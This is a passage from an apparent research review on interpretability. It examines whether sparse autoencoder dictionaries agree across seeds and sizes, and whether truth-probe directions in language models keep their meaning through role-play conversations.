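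These parts help identify the latent they came from. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the meta-SAE captured only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest could be noise or whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Fodor's question about what is left of "red" without "colour" applies here too. The decomposition doesn't show that the model has no single feature for Einstein.

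Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task, much as Kilgarriff thought a list of word senses should suit a purpose. They add that their methods don't identify which size suits which task. Their advice is hard to follow for an auditor looking for problems nobody has thought of, because the auditor can't check how well each size captures those problems.

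### Two seeds, two lists

Researchers choose a dictionary's size for a reason, but the random seed only sets the SAE's starting weights. A dictionary of the model's real features therefore shouldn't depend on the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

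"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares dictionaries that differ only in their random seed. It pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, once using the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once using the decoder directions. Two latents count as a shared feature if both searches pair them and both cosines are at least 0.7. For a layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared 30 per cent. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

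Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One was labelled as active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Using only that label, a language model could correctly predict 86.5 per cent of the time whether a text would activate the latent. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a quite different label. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

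Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it. On GPT-2, SAEs with a summed penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on smaller dictionaries with a summed penalty had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more hopeful. They want every SAE study to report how well its dictionary agrees with others from repeated runs. Their measure uses the best one-to-one pairing of *m* directions a₁, a₂, … in one dictionary with partners a′₁, a′₂, … in another:

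consistency = (|cos(a₁, a′₁)| + |cos(a₂, a′₂)| + … + |cos(aₘ, a′ₘ)|) / m

A score of 1 means that the two dictionaries contain the same directions, possibly in a different order or with opposite signs. For Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached about 0.80. Song and colleagues had tuned each design to maximise this score, so 0.80 shows what careful training can achieve, and a typical dictionary may do worse. Agreement was much higher for latents that were often active:

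| Times active per million tokens | Number of latents | Average cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similar directions also tended to have similar labels. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs. So the cosine between two directions carries some information about meaning, at least as language models describe it.

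The consistency of 0.80 and the overlap of 42 per cent, both from Pythia-160M, can both be correct because the first is an average cosine and the second is the share of pairs above a threshold of 0.7. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the threshold. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as large as Paulo and Belrose's and took their activations from a different part of the model. The two papers still disagree about design, since Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the summed penalty and Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. The tuning or the choice of model may explain this.

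SAEs trained from different seeds can disagree even when there is a true list of features to find. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The learned directions matched the true ones well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could represent the same feature almost equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

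### Good scores from nearly random directions

Researchers could accept some disagreement between dictionaries if another test identified the genuine latents. That test could plausibly be how easily someone can label a latent, or how useful the latent is for probing or steering. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether such tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from one that has hardly learned its directions.

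The study trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in the usual way and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. The second could adjust each direction, but had to keep its cosine similarity with the random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The third kept its encoder weights fixed at random values, which largely determined in advance what would activate each latent.

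The version with limited adjustment came close to the fully trained SAEs. Its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.73 against their 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak there, and 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out a named concept with a single latent. It captured 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with their 85 per cent.

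"Nearly random" directions can still learn a lot, though. A direction whose cosine with its starting point is 0.8 can have 36 per cent of its squared length in new, learned components. The completely fixed directions did worse, capturing 58 per cent of the variance and scoring between 0.57 and 0.62 on the editing test. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and that seems right.

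The criticism weakens one of Paulo and Belrose's arguments. They took the good labels of unmatched latents as a sign that each run misses real features, but a latent can have a good label even if the model doesn't use it. Agreement between seeds is better evidence, because two SAEs with different random starting points won't learn thousands of matching directions by luck. The 30 per cent they share must reflect something in the activations or the training method.

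Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data, with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each captured about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

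### Separating two kinds of cookie

If merged features make a latent's reading depend on context, a better training method might separate them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a main SAE together with a small second one that tries to rebuild the main SAE's directions, as in the Einstein experiment. The difference is that the main SAE now pays a penalty when the second one succeeds. For a direction that the second SAE rebuilds with error *e*, the penalty is

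p = exp(−e²/σ²)

where σ² is a setting that controls how quickly the penalty falls. It is close to 1 for a direction that is easy to build from shared parts and close to 0 for one that isn't. Training therefore pushes latents away from directions that are mixtures of others.

In an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 9B, one latent was active on both baked cookies and the cookies websites use to track visitors. In an SAE trained with the new penalty, one latent was active on food and two on web tracking. Both SAEs were trained on activations from the same model, and those activations must already have distinguished the two senses, or no SAE could have separated them. The apparent shift in what the "cookies" latent indicated therefore came from the dictionary. The penalty also separated Adobe Flash from sudden flashes and, in a larger version of GPT-2, "too hot" from "me too".

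These are selected examples, and the average improvement was small. In the GPT-2 model, latents' tendency to be active together fell by 7.5 per cent. Label scores rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 51.6 per cent of matched latents improved. Separate senses weren't always easier to label. The original "too" latent had a label score of 0.73, while its two replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. Levinson takes the Gemma results to indicate only the direction of the effect, because the Gemma training had not finished.

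The separation had a price, which was a 9.3 per cent increase in reconstruction error in the GPT-2 model. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, explain why some cost is to be expected. They compare three quantities: the average number of active latents, the reconstruction error, and how far the latents mix concepts. To measure mixing, they find the true concept closest to each latent and average the following over all latents:

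mixing = 1 − (cosine with the closest concept)²

Mixing is zero if every latent lines up with a single concept. For any limit on error, requiring less mixing can't reduce the number of active latents an SAE needs and may increase it. This follows from the definitions, because adding a requirement never improves the best available result.

The size of the cost depends on which concepts occur together. Suppose that concepts are either present or absent and that their directions are at right angles and have length one. For a dictionary with one concept per latent, Mencattini and colleagues derive a simple rule:

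average active latents + average squared error = average concepts per text

If texts contain three concepts on average and the SAE can use only two latents, each representing one concept, the average error is 1. But if two of the concepts nearly always occur together, the SAE can almost eliminate the error by using one latent for the pair and another for the third concept. Preventing this mixing means accepting either the error or a third active latent.

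The rule requires concepts at right angles, so it leaves out superposition, but simulations with 20 concepts in six dimensions showed the same trade-off. The rule also suggests that mixed latents are likely when concepts usually appear together. If a model's training text nearly always mentions deception together with crime, an SAE may merge them, and the merged latent would then mislead an auditor when a text contains only one.

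### Where the atomic theory conflicts with these results

Peng and colleagues expect large dictionaries to converge on one set of features, and they found many latents that recur across sizes and collections of text. Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose expect no such convergence. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| Study | Activations | What differed | Latents | Test of agreement | Result |
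|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Whole texts, embedding models | Size | 4,096, compared with larger dictionaries | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 70% matched |
| Paulo and Belrose | Tokens, Llama 3 8B | Seed | 131,072 | Encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% matched |
| Paulo and Belrose | Tokens, Pythia-160M | Seed | 32,768 | The same | 42% matched |
| Song and colleagues | Tokens, Pythia-160M | Seed | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |

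Much of the difference between 70 and 30 per cent could come from dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matching latents falls as dictionaries grow. This is consistent with the atomic theory, which predicts that the *number* of shared features will grow. Thirty per cent of 131,072 latents is about 39,000, almost ten times the size of the 4,096-entry dictionary. The novel latents that Leask and colleagues found also fit the theory, since a small dictionary should contain only the more common features.

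The matching rule probably matters less. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule that required agreement in both the encoder and the decoder. But the encoder and decoder cosine similarities were strongly correlated, and where the two searches produced different matches, the pairs were mostly dissimilar anyway.

The results on frequency mostly support the atomic theory. Common latents agreed best in the experiments of Peng and colleagues and of Song and colleagues, and SAEs recovered mainly common features from Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. However, Paulo and Belrose found that agreement doesn't rise steadily with frequency. The most frequently active latents had counterparts in all the other dictionaries, but many unmatched latents were also active more often than the typical matched one. If those unmatched latents represented single features, then under the theory a well-trained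 SAE should have found them every time. They could be mixtures, or training could have stopped at a poor solution. The theory covers only dictionaries whose error is close to the minimum, and Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many imperfect solutions in which training can get stuck.

The difference between kinds of model is a larger limitation. Results for embeddings of whole texts may not apply to activations for single tokens, which also reflect grammar, position and predictions of the next word.

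Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, study token activations in Gemma, Qwen and other models, and report dictionaries with "stability" scores above 98 out of 100. Their score measures whether the entries within a single dictionary overlap so little that one combination can't be confused with another. With K active entries, their measure of overlap has to stay below 1/(2K − 1), which is about 0.01 when K is 50. TopK SAEs for Gemma and Qwen scored only 39 to 54 on this test, although TopK was among the most consistent designs across Song and colleagues' runs. Both results can be true, because an SAE might learn the same overlapping entries every time. Hu and colleagues' scores support the idea that an activation can have just one description in a given dictionary, but they don't show that a second run would produce the same dictionary.

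The views conflict directly over what happens in very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues think that latents increasingly become combinations, like "Einstein". Peng and colleagues think that combinations appear at intermediate sizes and then break up. As evidence, they compared the directions of latents for words with different opening letters, such as "ap" and "ad". Their median cosine similarity was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 entries and 0.008 in one of 131,072, so their shared component had almost disappeared.

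One explanation would reconcile the two. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries averaged 35 to 44 active latents at every size, even though the largest had 128 times as many entries as the smallest. If the activations need more than 44 features, an SAE under that limit has to combine some of them, however many entries it has. The summed penalty also encourages combining features, as the "Lily" example shows. A TopK SAE with room for two active latents on "Lily" gains nothing by turning off "names", because it isn't penalized for how strongly they activate. Dorrell's proof and the return of broad latents in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries are compatible because they concern different penalties.

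Allowing more active latents reduced agreement between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. A defender of the atomic theory can say that Paulo and Belrose allowed too many for that layer, and Song and colleagues did find, using artificial data, that too many active latents can harm consistency.

A decisive experiment would use the token activations of one language model and vary the seed, the dictionary size and the number of active latents together. Researchers would choose the number of active latents by a rule announced beforehand, such as the value that gives the best agreement in a separate set of runs. They would also need to give every dictionary different starting weights, because Korznikov and colleagues noticed that directions tend to stay near their starting points. If two dictionaries began with the same random directions, and each direction drifted independently to a cosine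 of 0.8 with its starting point, matching directions would still have a cosine of about 0.64 with each other, even though the dictionaries had learned nothing in common.

If the atomic theory is right, the number of latents found in every run should keep rising with dictionary size and should include nearly all the common ones. The "names" latent should become active on "Lily" again, and a meta-SAE should be able to break down fewer and fewer latents. If Leask and colleagues are right, common latents should keep splitting and combining differently from one run to the next, even with the best number of active latents. Repeating the experiment with frozen random directions would show how much agreement the training method can produce without learning the directions.

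## Whether a direction keeps its meaning through a conversation

A dictionary would mislead its users if its entries indicated different things at different points in a conversation, even if every training run reproduced it. The most direct evidence that this can happen comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction that separated true answers from false ones, kept it fixed, and tracked its readings as conversations went on. On some questions, the true and false answers swapped positions along that direction.

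### Fitting a "factuality" direction

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" right about as often as "no", so a direction that only detected the word "yes" would do no better than chance. The researchers also removed ambiguous questions by hand.

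Some questions were generic and covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, or the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

The model processed each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and the researchers recorded its activation at the answer word. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard kind of probe, to 90 per cent of the generic questions and tested it on the rest. Because the researchers supplied the answers, they could get a reading for both, including the one the model would not have chosen.

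Write φ(q, a) for the regression's score for answer *a* to question *q*. A positive score classes the answer as factual. If a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one, the margin is a sum over all the questions in a set:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

In a made-up example, a direction gives the true answer to a question a score of 2 and the false answer −3, so the margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the margin becomes −1 − 2 = −3, and the direction ranks the false answer above the true one.

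The margin doesn't change when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. If the original scores both fell by 4, to −2 and −7, the margin would still be 5, but a monitor with its threshold at zero would class both answers as false. Plots of the separate scores help check for such shifts. In one of the conversations, they show a general slide towards "non-factual" as well as a reversal.

### Opposite day

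The first test was a short prompt in which a user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply plays along by denying that it is opposite day. Two sample questions with false answers follow, and one of the answers places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica.

With no prompt, the direction cleanly separated true from false answers to science questions it had not been fitted to. The announcement weakened the separation, and the sample answers reversed it. A direction for "ethics", fitted in the same way to moral questions, reversed too. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern, with more noise, in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

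The direction may never have represented factuality. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so the true answer is normally also the expected one, and a regression can't separate the two unless the prompt makes them differ. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction to generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labelled the answers by the facts in both cases. A direction that tracked the expected answer would get about half of these training examples wrong. They used this more robust direction for their main tests on conversations.

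### Two replayed conversations

Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma two scripted conversations as though it had written them, and asked it their questions at successive points. One conversation, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, is about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was. The margin for questions about the topic became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers also changed, as the percentages of factually correct answers show:

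| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

A model that was merely confused would answer about half of these balanced questions correctly, so a score of 0 means that Gemma got every one wrong. The fall to 63.3 per cent on identity questions is also understandable, since whether a question is generic depends on the conversation, and the model had just called itself a god.

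The figures for consciousness depend on counting a denial of experience as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation is less ambiguous. In both conversations, the answers reversed along with the activations, so anyone reading the answers could have seen that something had changed. But people who build lie detectors hope to use activations to detect when a model says something false that it represents as false, and this direction could not have done that here.

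The reversal doesn't seem to have been caused by replaying a script someone else wrote. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies. The reversal also appeared in most of the layers where the regression could reliably separate true answers from false ones.

The same problem appeared when logistic regression was replaced with Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction without true or false labels by requiring that the two possible answers to a question receive opposite scores. With an empty prompt, 70 of 100 runs produced directions that classified at least 90 per cent of the held-out generic questions correctly. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance on questions about its topic, and sometimes on generic questions too.

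### Roles, stories and model size

In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn. A gradual statistical drift of activations along a text could not produce these swings.

Stories had much less effect. After Gemma appeared to have written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its readings for questions on the topic barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them more, but still far less than the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings depend on the role the model is playing, not just on the ideas in the text.

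A change of role could also undo part of the shift. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then moved part of the way back towards the true answers. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly, so the margin doesn't simply track the model's answers.

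The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change on the topic questions. Size itself may affect the reversal, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long context.

### When steering changes sign

The direction in these tests comes from the answer word, which is too late to influence that answer. To study how a direction affects the answer, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different one at the token before it, to predict whether "yes" was factually correct. When no conversation came before the question, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to every question.

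After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made Gemma more likely to say "no" to chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, adding it had its usual effect. An auditor who checked the direction only in the consciousness conversation could have concluded that it was safe to reuse.

This is evidence that one direction's effect can reverse, but it doesn't show that the first direction causes any answers, because the two directions come from different positions. Lampinen and colleagues also leave open how the model produces the reversal.

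### Changed meaning or wrong label

The readings may have flipped because the direction represented truth at first and later came to represent something else. Or the direction may always have represented what the model's current role treats as true, in which case the label "truth" was wrong from the start. In an ordinary chat, the role is a helpful assistant that accepts the facts, so nobody would notice the mistake.

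We have reason to expect a model to represent truth relative to a role. People with very different beliefs wrote its training text, so predicting the next word often requires working out what a particular writer believes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a related 2024 proposal by Joshi and colleagues that models group truthful and untruthful personas, and that these groups explain how truthfulness carries over between contexts.

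If the direction's meaning had simply reversed, generic questions should have flipped too, but they didn't. Anyone who thinks the meaning changed therefore has to say that it changed for only one topic, and that in the argument it changed back whenever the other side spoke. A fixed label that refers to the role accounts for both facts.

Opposite day helps to rule out another label for the direction, "the expected reply". A player still believes that the Sun is larger than the Earth while saying the reverse. The table shows how a direction should rank the true answer against the false one, depending on what the direction marks.

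| Setting | Truth | What the role treats as true | The expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Opposite day | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Chakras conversation, generic question | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Chakras conversation, chakra question | Higher | Lower | Lower |

The original direction behaved like the expected reply. The refitted direction behaved like the role's view of the truth, although its success on opposite day only reflects its training. A more serious weakness of the control is that truth and the role's view agree in both conditions used for fitting. The regression therefore could not distinguish them, and the refitted direction's later flip can't show that a direction for truth itself changed its meaning.

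The direction could also combine two dictionary entries whose meanings are stable. Suppose an answer scores 1 for matching the facts and 2 for matching the speaker's stance, and the direction adds these scores. Before the conversation, the true answer matches both and scores 3, while the false answer matches neither and scores 0, so the margin is 3. Afterwards, the true answer matches only the facts and scores 1, while the false answer matches only the stance and scores 2. The margin is now −1, though neither entry has changed meaning. Opposite-day training would not remove the stance entry, because the speaker's real stance still matches the facts.

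Lampinen and colleagues tested regression directions, not the SAE latents that make up a concept dictionary. Their warning that latents may not keep their meanings through a conversation is reasonable, but a regression direction can flip without any latent flipping. The study also covered only a few conversations and concepts, because each conversation needs its own set of questions.

If the label was wrong, the direction could stay in the dictionary with its description corrected to "what the current role treats as true". The entry would then follow a fixed rule, just as the word "I" always refers to whoever is speaking. Users would need to know which role the model was playing, and they could no longer check facts with the entry alone. If the meaning changed without any rule, no new description would help.

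Relabelling also doesn't explain the steering result. If a direction means "my role accepts this", strengthening it should make "yes" more likely in any role, but after the chakras conversation, strengthening a direction fitted to predict "yes" made "yes" less likely. Later layers may respond to the same direction differently in different contexts, as in the invented "antivirus" example. If so, a corrected label would still describe what the direction represents, but not what strengthening it does.

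### Separating truth from the role

To separate truth from the role's view, researchers need cases where the two conflict. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, a model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who rejects the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Harry Potter wizard. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's instructions, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the prompt.

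Each probe's score is how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. On Gemma 3 27B, one earlier probe's score fell from 0.982 to 0.201 when both answers followed the same instructions. Earlier probes also failed to separate truth from instruction-following. In one test, the correct answer to 7 + 6 broke a formatting rule and a wrong answer followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answer higher.

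Another test comes close to showing that a direction was mislabeled. The instructions describe a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leave the model free to agree or disagree. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.000, so it always ranked Nora's belief above the truth. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on similar statements plus questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, and this probe scored 0.999. The activations therefore contained a direction that followed the truth in this test, but the first probe had learned a different one.

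The new probe also worked well when Gemma 3 27B played the anti-factual characters. It scored 0.945 on answers in their original contexts and 0.900 when both answers followed the character's instructions. Scores were lower for some roles, and the second score was only 0.693 for the wizard.

These results favour the wrong-label explanation, but they don't settle the chakras case. The added questions resemble opposite-day training, which did not stop Lampinen and colleagues' direction from flipping in the same model. The new probe reads the marker at the end of the model's turn instead of the answer word, which may help. But it has been tested only on single questions after brief instructions, while the chakras script builds up a role over several turns. Someone should test the new probe on that script. If the probe still ranked true answers higher, the original direction almost certainly had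 the wrong label. If it flipped, the cause could be a real change of meaning or another property that the training had failed to separate from truth.

Role-play doesn't flip every truth probe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had the same Llama 3.3 model play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared a truth probe's scores for false statements the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", with its scores for false statements on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. When instructions or examples in the prompt set up the role, the believed falsehoods scored only somewhat higher than the rejected ones and did not reach the range of true statements.

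If the probe marked the role's view, its readings should have moved much further. They may not have because the statements appeared in the user's messages and so didn't count as the character's own claims. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements into the model's turn made little difference. Fine-tuning a model on harmful medical advice did shift the probe's readings considerably. However, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and a fixed dictionary might need rebuilding afterward for other reasons.

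A probe can also track something narrower than a role. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then kept it fixed as the user replied. When asked to answer again, Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers, which came from 80 distinct questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of those questions. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model settles on rather than truth. In four other models, the pattern did not hold on questions the probe had not seen, so this interpretation may not generalize well either.

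A good truth direction should be somewhat sensitive to context. If a text says that four children are playing in water, the direction should rate "The children are wet" as more likely. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes on Llama 2 models and OLMo do respond to such premises. But when they trained the probes on sentences without premises, an unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, often moved the score about as far as a relevant one. We would not expect this from any sensible label for the direction, whether the label mentioned truth or a role.

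Schouten and colleagues also have some causal evidence. Moving a premise's activation towards "false" lowered the probe's probability for conclusions that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points. So at least part of the information in these directions influences how the model represents later sentences.

For other concepts, the information may move to a different direction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) looked for signs that a model represents when a question lacks necessary details. The direction fitted to conversations lay 57 to 81 degrees away from the subspace fitted to single questions. A probe trained on conversations worked well, but a classifier given only the words of the user's messages did nearly as well, so the probe may have detected little more than wording.

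### Words rearranged by examples

Earlier work seemed to show that context changes the meanings of ordinary words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They wrote long sequences by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model only the sequences, and it had to predict words that could come next.

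For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the activations over a recent stretch of text and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough text, the averages formed a grid like the hidden one. In a second task, they arranged words in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite in a later layer, as they were in the ring.

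The result was different for words that already had a strong order. When the hidden ring shuffled the days of the week, the context added a new structure without erasing the old one. The two main directions still showed the ordinary Monday-to-Sunday circle, and the shuffled ring appeared in the next two. Even so, the model learned to predict the shuffled neighbours.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes a simpler cause for the grid. Some attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step, copy information from the previous token into the current one. In these sequences the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so each occurrence of "apple" picks up a trace of one of its neighbours. Over many occurrences, the average for a word with original vector *e* becomes roughly

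e′ = e + average of its neighbours' vectors

Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, and a plot of the results showed a clear grid.

The predictions could come from a second group of heads, which look up what followed the current word earlier in the text. Switching off the 32 heads that do this most strongly cut accuracy from about 90 to 40 per cent but left the grid intact. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to about 30 per cent and broke up the grid. So the model can have the grid and still do badly at the task, which suggests that the grid is a by-product. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) is consistent with this, since it reproduces the rearrangement but reports that models often can't use the new structure flexibly.

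Arditi acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete. Previous-token heads work from the start of a text, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. The experiments also covered only the grid task. But if copying is the main cause, "apple" after "bird" is still represented as "apple", with a trace of "bird" added. A dictionary could describe that activation with one entry for the current word and another for the previous word, without either entry changing meaning.

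## Whether the effect of context follows rules

A fixed set of latents could still describe a model if context changed their activity or meaning in predictable ways. Researchers would then need a rule for those changes as well as a list of latents. The simplest candidate is that adding a word to a phrase can activate more latents but never deactivates any.

### The yellow shovel

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this rule with adjectives in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They reasoned that a yellow shovel is as much a shovel as any other, so the word "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should activate every latent it activates alone, plus some for yellow.

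The study used 200 noun phrases, each in the frame "This is a shovel". Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives before each noun, mostly for qualities such as colour, size and condition, and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. Write S₀ for the latents active on the bare noun and Sₖ for those active on the same noun after *k* adjectives. Then

lost share = (number of latents in S₀ but not in Sₖ) / (number of latents in S₀)

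If 50 latents are active on "shovel" and 30 of them are still active on it in "yellow shovel", the lost share is 40 per cent.

Across eight language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, adding adjectives typically removed between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's latents. The loss rose with the number of adjectives, but the first adjective usually removed the most. The loss also rose with depth, and in the later layers a single adjective removed about half of the noun's latents.

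An SAE can follow the rule when its input does. Bolik and colleagues also made artificial activations by adding up known, nearly perpendicular features, and trained SAEs on them. When two features were present together, the active latents were largely the ones each feature activated alone, if the SAE was large enough.

Part of the loss in real models follows from the design of TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active per token, so a newly active latent has to displace another. This applies to the GPT-2 dictionaries in the study, but the Gemma SAEs also lost latents, even though they have no fixed number per token.

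### Where the lost latents went

A latent that is missing at one layer may have been active at an earlier one. To check, Bolik and colleagues applied the SAE for the layer where a latent went missing to the activations of every earlier layer. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60 per cent of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer in the same phrase, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for latents lost in early and late layers. These figures are rough, because an SAE trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another, but they suggest that the model often represents the information at some layer and that a dictionary for a single layer misses it.

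They also looked at each lost latent's value before the encoder sets low values to zero. A strongly negative value would mean that the adjective had pushed the activation away from what the latent detects, while a value near zero would mean only that the activation contained little of what the latent detects. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. Mistral 7B was the exception, with nearly all of them negative.

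Counting latents as on or off can exaggerate the change, because the Gemma SAEs set any value below a learned threshold to zero. If a latent's threshold is 0.5 and its value falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the count records a complete loss.

Interference could produce such falls, since the directions an adjective adds may overlap with those of the noun. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random mixtures of up to 2,000 latent directions to the noun's activation. In some layers, this removed about as many latents as real adjectives did. But in the Gemma models it did so mainly in early and middle layers, while the losses from real adjectives grew towards the last layers. Interference probably explains only part of the pattern. But random directions are an imperfect substitute for real adjectives, because the directions for "yellow" may overlap with those for "shovel" more than a random mixture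 would.

Feature absorption is another possible cause, since a latent for old tools, say, might keep a general latent for tools from firing. The Gemma SAEs were trained with a Matryoshka objective, which reduces absorption, yet their losses resembled those of the other SAEs. This counts against absorption as the main cause, but the SAEs without that objective all belonged to other models. Comparing SAEs with and without it on the same model would give stronger evidence.

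Some of the lost latents may have had nothing to do with shovels. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after "a", and a latent that responds to that position should stop activating when "yellow" comes between them. This would help explain why the first adjective caused the largest loss. Bolik and colleagues found that the lost latents' labels scored slightly worse than the labels of those that remained, but they didn't separate latents for grammar from latents for meaning. Without that separation, the result refutes the simple rule for the whole set of active latents, but not for the subset that a person would call the meaning of "shovel".

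### Why an SAE is indifferent to word order

The rule might also fail because SAEs learn from each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the usual training objective amounts to assuming that the concepts in one token are independent of those in the next.

The argument starts from the loss for a whole text. Let xₜ be the activation at token *t*, x̂ₜ its rebuilt copy, zₜ the list of latent strengths and R(zₜ) the sparsity penalty:

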